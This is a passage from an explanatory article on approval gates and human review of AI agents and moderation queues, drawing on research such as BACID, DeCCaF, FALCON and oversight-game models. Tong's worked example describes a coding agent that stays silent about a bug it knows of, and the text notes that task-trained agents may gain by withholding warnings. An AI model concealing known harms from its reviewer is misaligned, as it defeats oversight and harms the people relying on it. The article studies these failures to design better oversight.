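1. When a post arrives, BACID provisionally keeps or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss.
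2. It multiplies that loss per period, *r*, by the number of periods for which people will view the post, ℓ, and by a small constant, β. If the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting, the post joins the review queue.
3. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, and sends the oldest post of that type.

With four types and a maximum lifetime of 100 periods, β is 1/√400, or 0.05. A post with r = 0.5 and ℓ = 100 scores 2.5, so it joins the queue if at most two similar posts are waiting. A post with r = 0.1 and the same ℓ scores 0.5, so it joins only if none are waiting.

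Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but knows all the arrivals in advance. For K types of post, BACID's average extra loss per period is at most of order √(Kℓ) + K, where ℓ is the longest lifetime, so posts that last 100 times as long raise the first term only tenfold. If the platform reviews nothing, or queues everything, the extra loss can grow in proportion to ℓ. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth than the square root of ℓ.

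### When new types never reach the front of the queue

A second problem arises when the algorithm must learn the average harm from the reviewers' labels. These labels arrive late, and the delay depends on what the algorithm queues and what it sends for review first. Lykouris and Weng show that the usual optimistic approach can fail completely. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but videos have a much shorter lifetime. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels for videos, the algorithm estimates their average harm at zero and keeps them all.

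The remedy, OLBACID, adds a queue for posts whose type has too few labels to classify safely. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all the reviewers' capacity. The guarantee gains an extra term of order Kℓ/√T, ignoring logarithms, which shrinks as the number of periods T grows. A third version, COLBACID, describes types by features, as a linear bandit does, and groups types that take a similar time to review. Its guarantee depends on the number of features and groups instead of the number of types.

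An approval gate can have the same problem if a request from a rarely used tool waits behind a stream of routine ones. The shop could reserve the next free review for a request of any type that has too few answers, with at most one such request waiting at a time.

The comparison with content moderation is limited because a moderator can reverse a provisional decision to keep a post, while an agent's risky actions, such as deleting the orders table, have to wait for review because nobody can undo them. Lykouris and Weng also assume reviewers are always right, however long the queue is.

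### Choosing the right reviewer at the right time

A method can instead learn which mistakes each reviewer tends to make. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, which does this for teams that check possible fraud. One model predicts whether a case is fraudulent. A second model, shared across the team, predicts whether a given analyst would judge the case correctly, and it learns from only one analyst's answer per case. An optimizer then assigns a batch of cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions, with extra weight on expensive mistakes and a limit on each person's workload.

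Assigning a batch of requests together can produce more correct decisions than assigning each one separately. Suppose one reviewer is right about 95% of database requests and 90% of emails, and another about 90% and 60%. The batch has one database request and one email, and each reviewer can take only one. The first reviewer should take the email, despite being more accurate on database requests than on emails, because the expected number of correct answers is then 1.80, compared with 1.55 the other way around.

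Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications based on real ones, with teams of nine synthetic analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, it lowered the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The synthetic analysts' error rates depended on the case but didn't rise with fatigue. Training the second model also requires knowing which applications really were fraudulent. A gate with only approvals and rejections can learn that two reviewers differ, but not which one is mistaken.

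FALCON, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accounts for fatigue when deciding whether a person or a classifier should handle each case. It bases the decision on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled. The simulated person's performance improves at first, peaks and then declines. Because each referral can make the person less reliable later, FALCON is trained with reinforcement learning, under a constraint on the share of cases it refers.

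The table shows results on everyday images in 100 categories. Scores are accuracy averaged over all ways of splitting the work between the person and the classifier. Every method was trained on the fatigue pattern in question.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON also scored highest on three other image datasets, by about one to one and a half points. Its advantage was small when the person stayed accurate, so a team should find out how quickly its reviewers tire before adopting anything this complex. Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with the radiologists' curve, and it again beat the alternatives, but the answers were still simulated. The model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that a person recovers only between sessions.

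FALCON hands cases to the classifier when the person is tired. A gate that did the same would let more doubtful actions run without review late in the day. The shop should hold doubtful production changes until the next morning instead.

### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

Even a rested, careful reviewer may lack information that the agent has. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses whether to act or ask while a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can step in only if the agent asks. They prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' rewards, the agent can't benefit at the person's expense by acting more independently. In their main test, language models played both roles and learned to reduce safety violations, so the test doesn't show how people would behave.

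In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds private knowledge on both sides. The person knows her own preferences, and the agent knows the quality of its proposed action. In one example, a coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login code for a chief executive who can't read the code. The change is worth 430 if it is sound and −840 if it has a hidden bug. She puts the chance of a bug at 30%, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve.

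The agent has read the code and knows about the bug. Asking would add a loss of 100, and the reviewer would approve anyway, so the agent doesn't ask. The change runs and causes a loss of 840. If she and the agent had both understood that it asks only about harmful changes, she would have inferred from the request that there was a bug. She would have stopped the change, and the total loss would have been 100.

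Tong's main result gives the exact thresholds. The agent assigns a probability *b* that this executive minds such bugs. If a request works as a warning, the agent should ask whenever *b* × 840 is more than 100, or *b* > 0.12, regardless of the executive's earlier estimate of the risk. If she ignores the fact that the agent asked, it gains from asking only if her own estimate of the risk is also above 430/1,270, or 0.34. Her estimate of 0.30 is just below that, so the harm happens although the agent knew about it.

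Over repeated rounds, the reviewer can learn from visible failures, but only after harmful changes have run. The agent can also start asking before she responds to its warnings, to change how she treats the next request. Tong shows that this is better than never asking, provided *b* is above 0.12 divided by the discount factor, which measures how much later rounds count. With a factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.13.

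These results are purely theoretical. Tong assumes that the agent and the person want the same outcome, that the agent knows for certain whether its action is harmful, and that the person can only accept an action or stop it. The exact thresholds also require just two types of person and two levels of quality, independent of each other. The shared goal is the most doubtful assumption, because an agent trained to finish tasks may do better by saying nothing. A gate could allow for this by showing the reviewer any warning the agent gives about its own proposal, while ignoring its reassurances.

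Tong also suggests that requests carry more information when they are rare. In the shop's example, the reviewer rejected seven of 100 prompts. If the gate requested approval only for the ten production actions, six would deserve rejection, so a request would be a much stronger sign of trouble. The theory doesn't show whether people would then read more carefully.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the exports that should never run but get approval 30% of the time.

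| Remedy | Effect on the exports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three reviewers | Approval rate falls to 22% | Calculation, assuming independent mistakes |
| Approval required from two reviewers | Approval rate falls to 9% | Calculation, assuming independent mistakes |
| A model of each reviewer's mistakes | Exports go to the more reliable reviewer | Alves and colleagues' test with synthetic analysts |
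| Test requests with known answers | Designer can estimate *r* and correct the approval rate | Calculation |
| Outcome checks that reveal a fifth of the harmful exports | Approval rate falls to 24% | Calculation |
| Better evidence on screen | Reviewer can recognize the harm | Tong's theory, for a credible warning |

A majority vote of three reviewers leaves the exports just above the blocking threshold, while requiring two reviewers to both approve brings them well below it. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable actions, only 90% of those actions get both approvals, so the gate will automate much less. Extra reviewers help little if they are all tired at the same hour or see the same misleading description.

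The shop could measure carelessness directly by occasionally showing the reviewer a test export that it will never run, whatever the answer. Suppose it runs one test a day for 50 days and the reviewer approves 15. Then *r* is probably between 18% and 45%. If the approval rate for real exports is 30% and well measured, between zero and 15% of them deserve approval, and the gate can safely block exports. This works only if the reviewer treats tests like real requests, and the gate has to leave the tests out of its training data.

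Outcome checks can correct a careless approval after the damage appears, much as HR-Bandit recovers from a doctor's bad advice, but they can't correct a mistaken rejection. They also come too late for an export, because nobody can recall a customer list once it has left the company.

Better evidence is the only one of these remedies that helps a careful reviewer who lacks a crucial fact. Three reviewers would probably all have approved the cleanup script in the earlier example, which deleted the last good backup. The gate could have checked whether another copy existed and put the answer at the top of the request. In Tong's example, evidence that raised the executive's estimate of the risk from 30% to 35% would have changed her decision.
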